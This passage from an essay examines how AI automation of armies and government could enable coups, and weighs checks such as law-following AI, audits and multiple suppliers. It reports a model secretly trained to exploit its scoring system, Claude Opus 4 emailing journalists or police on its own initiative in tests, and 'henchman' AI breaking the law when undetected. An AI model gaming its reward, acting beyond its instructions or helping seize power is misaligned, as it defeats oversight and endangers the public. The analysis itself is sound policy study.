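Governments also depend on their security forces, so they have to avoid angering soldiers and police too much, or harming the communities they come from. Automated forces would have no such ties, and AI surveillance might let the government stop a protest before it began. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws. Voters would find it hard to tell who had made a decision, let alone reverse it.

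Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people. The evidence on rentier states is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian.

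The example of oil states may also understate the danger, because oil states still need people, whereas a fully automated state would not need taxpayers, workers or soldiers. The shah of Iran had plenty of oil money in 1978, but oil workers went on strike and production fell sharply. The following February, his army declared itself neutral and his government collapsed. Oil had reduced his dependence on taxpayers, but not on workers or soldiers.

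Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, through feedback loops that only make matters worse. He argues that people organise and fight back, and that they may do so before advanced AI arrives, simply because they expect it.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that resistance would work. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing politicians and public opinion, and a state that refuses to automate may fall behind its rivals. The disagreement over resistance is partly about timing, because strikers lose most of their power over an employer once it has replaced them. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early on, when the harm is hardest to see. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

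### How many people would a ruler still need?

Aircraft without pilots on board still need people on the ground. In 2011 David Cloud reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that the US Air Force needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people per mission, although its missions were much shorter. In Ukraine, drones do much of the killing, but most still have human operators, and other people assemble, arm and repair them. More capable AI could take over much of this work, though flying a drone and analysing its video are easier to automate than changing its engine in the field.

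Maintenance staff might be a weaker check than soldiers. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz pointed out that someone still has to build, program and maintain drones, but he thought a programmer or electrician could justify his job to himself more easily than a soldier who kills dissidents. This is plausible, since an electrician may never see what the drone does.

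Even if technicians do refuse to work, their refusal may take effect too slowly. Suppose 2 per cent of a ruler's working robots break down each day and nobody repairs them. After three days he still has 94 per cent of them, which is probably enough to finish a coup. After two months he has about 30 per cent. A strike could therefore threaten a dictatorship that had to last for years, but the ruler would have those two months to find other technicians or threaten the ones he had.

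A supplier can act faster if its equipment depends on a service it controls. Ukrainian drones lost their Starshield connection in a single day, but Anthropic couldn't switch off the models it had already delivered to the Pentagon. Armies have good reason to avoid weapons that others can turn off, so they will probably try hardest to remove the supplier's veto from the systems that matter most.

The third step of the argument is therefore plausible but easy to exaggerate. Automation could greatly reduce the number of people a ruler needs, but he would still depend on a smaller group with scarce skills, at least until machines could also maintain and supply one another.

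### Would rivals keep one another in check?

*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety, argues that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. If several groups had powerful AI, each might stop the others from taking over.

Whether this works depends on how large the leader's advantage is and whether the others cooperate. Suppose one group is twice as strong as each of two rivals, and *m* in the contest formula is 4. The leader has a 94 per cent chance of winning each contest if it fights them one at a time, but only a 50 per cent chance if they join forces first. The rivals have a coordination problem much like the officers', since neither wants to challenge the leader alone.

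*All Watched Over* also acknowledges that better AI has required ever more computing power, data and electricity, so only a few organisations may be able to afford the best systems. Orwell would have expected such an expensive technology to concentrate power. Cheaper models a few months behind the best would help prevent this only if that lead wasn't enough to win.

A balance of power between rivals doesn't necessarily protect the public. Two countries with robot armies may deter each other while each government uses its own army against its people. Their competition also gives both a reason to automate faster. A rival inside the country protects the public better, but only if it can physically resist. For example, a second AI company with no weapons could expose a coup without being able to stop it.

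### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If machines replace soldiers who can refuse illegal orders, one remedy is to build machines that refuse them too. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose this in *Law-Following AI*, contrasting such systems with "AI henchmen", which serve their user loyally and break the law whenever they expect to get away with it. A henchman might decline to rob a bank because the police would trace the robbery to its user, while a law-following system would decline even if nobody could find out.

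O'Keefe et al.'s proposal focuses mainly on central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules against injuring other people, and doesn't require perfect obedience to every law. It would give AI systems legal duties without rights. Anyone who wanted to use such a system in a high-stakes setting, especially government, would first have to show that it followed the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also calls for this check before AI exercises government power.

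O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, explain why the case for law-following AI is strongest in government. Courts often can't punish officials because of legal immunity or presidential pardons. The threat of prison or disgrace has even less effect on a machine that simply does what its user wants. The researchers also argue that laws passed by an elected legislature have a better claim to constrain AI than a company's moral principles, and that courts can settle disputes about what those laws mean.

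Law-following AI could even be a better check on coups than people are. Suppose each of 100 guards has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to take part in a coup. About ten will refuse, which is too few to stop it. If 100 copies of one model with the same chance of refusing replaced the guards, either all the copies would refuse, leaving the coup without troops, or none would. Uncertainty about what others will do keeps human officers from acting, but the copies wouldn't face it. However, refusal would then depend on a single design, with nobody left to refuse if it failed.

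Automating force is difficult partly because it requires legal judgment. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But exam questions supply the facts, and a police robot would have to work out whether a man was carrying a gun or a phone.

If unlawful orders were rare, even an accurate system would refuse more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the system refuses 99 per cent of unlawful orders but also 1 per cent of lawful ones. For every unlawful order it stops, it refuses about 100 lawful ones. Commanders would soon demand a way to override it, and a president planning a coup could use the override as well. An independent lawyer could review the refusals, but an hour's wait for an answer would be too long during a battle.

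A ruler may also be able to make his orders lawful. In 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, while armed Nazis stood in the building. A machine that followed enacted law might have obeyed him from then on, unless it could judge that the vote itself was invalid. Less drastically, governments can stretch existing laws. Patel points out that the US National Security Agency once justified collecting practically every American's phone records by citing its authority to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. A secret court approved the programme. An AI that accepted the government's interpretation of the law would have helped collect the records.

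A system that enforced every law exactly could be oppressive. Many rules are tolerable only because officials overlook small violations. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that law-following AI probably shouldn't obey many laws perfectly, so someone has to choose how much lawbreaking to allow.

### Audits and divided control

Someone also has to check that a system will refuse. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a test in which researchers secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The team that failed could only send the model requests and had no access to its weights or training data. This is encouraging for audits, but only if developers give auditors much more access than a customer gets. The auditors also knew to look for something suspicious,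 and nobody had designed the model to survive a determined search.

An audit covers only the version the auditors examined. Someone who controls the weights can retrain the model afterwards to stop it refusing orders, so an army would also need a way to prove its robots were running the approved version.

*AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose three companies each supply a third of the robots, and a coup needs the robots of at least two. If a plotter has an independent chance *q* of corrupting each company's robots, his chance of corrupting enough of them is:

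3q²(1 − q) + q³

If *q* is 10 per cent, this is 2.8 per cent, so dividing the force makes a coup much less likely. If *q* is 60 per cent, it is 65 per cent, which is worse than relying on one supplier. Dividing the force therefore helps only if each supplier is more likely than not to resist. It helps much less if the chances aren't independent, for example because a president can order all three companies to install the same update.

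Fisher adds that legislatures and courts should use AI themselves, because their human staff couldn't keep up with an automated executive. An AI working for a parliamentary committee might read millions of orders and find the few that were illegal. But to stop those orders, the committee would still need either the executive's robots to comply with a court's ruling or somebody else strong enough to enforce it.

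### Who decides what the systems refuse?

At present, developers make most of these decisions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to guide the model's training, says that Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This is an attempt to replace the check that Arendt described. But Anthropic can change the document, and it doesn't cover every specialised model the company builds.

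A model that acts on its own judgment can also make mistakes. In tests Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or the police about serious wrongdoing by its users when it had the tools and was instructed to take initiative. Anthropic warned that the model might act on incomplete or misleading information. An enemy could exploit the same tendency in a military system by feeding it false evidence that its commander was planning a massacre.

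Patel thinks AI systems need a robust moral sense of their own, but admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". He likes Amodei's suggestion that different companies should give their models different principles and let users choose. This may work for someone who wants help with a business plan, but it doesn't work for an army, because the user is the government. A ruler who could choose would pick the most obedient model, even though the people who most need protection are those the government might attack.

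Patel also thinks letting the government dictate AI's values would be very dangerous. Officials could describe a model that refuses illegal orders as an "autonomy risk" and ban it. Leaving the choice to companies avoids this, but gives unelected executives a say over the army. *All Watched Over* favours training models to observe limits, but denies that a model's good character can replace the democratic process.

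A legislature could pass public rules on what military and police AI must refuse, and require the consent of more than one institution to change them. Suppose the robots accepted new rules only if two of three bodies approved: the president's office, the legislature and the highest court. A president would then need only one accomplice, perhaps a chief justice whom he had bribed or threatened. Norms would still matter, because the president couldn't change the rules if both other bodies refused and each trusted the other to keep refusing. But those two bodies would have to prevent what thousands of soldiers can now prevent by refusing orders.
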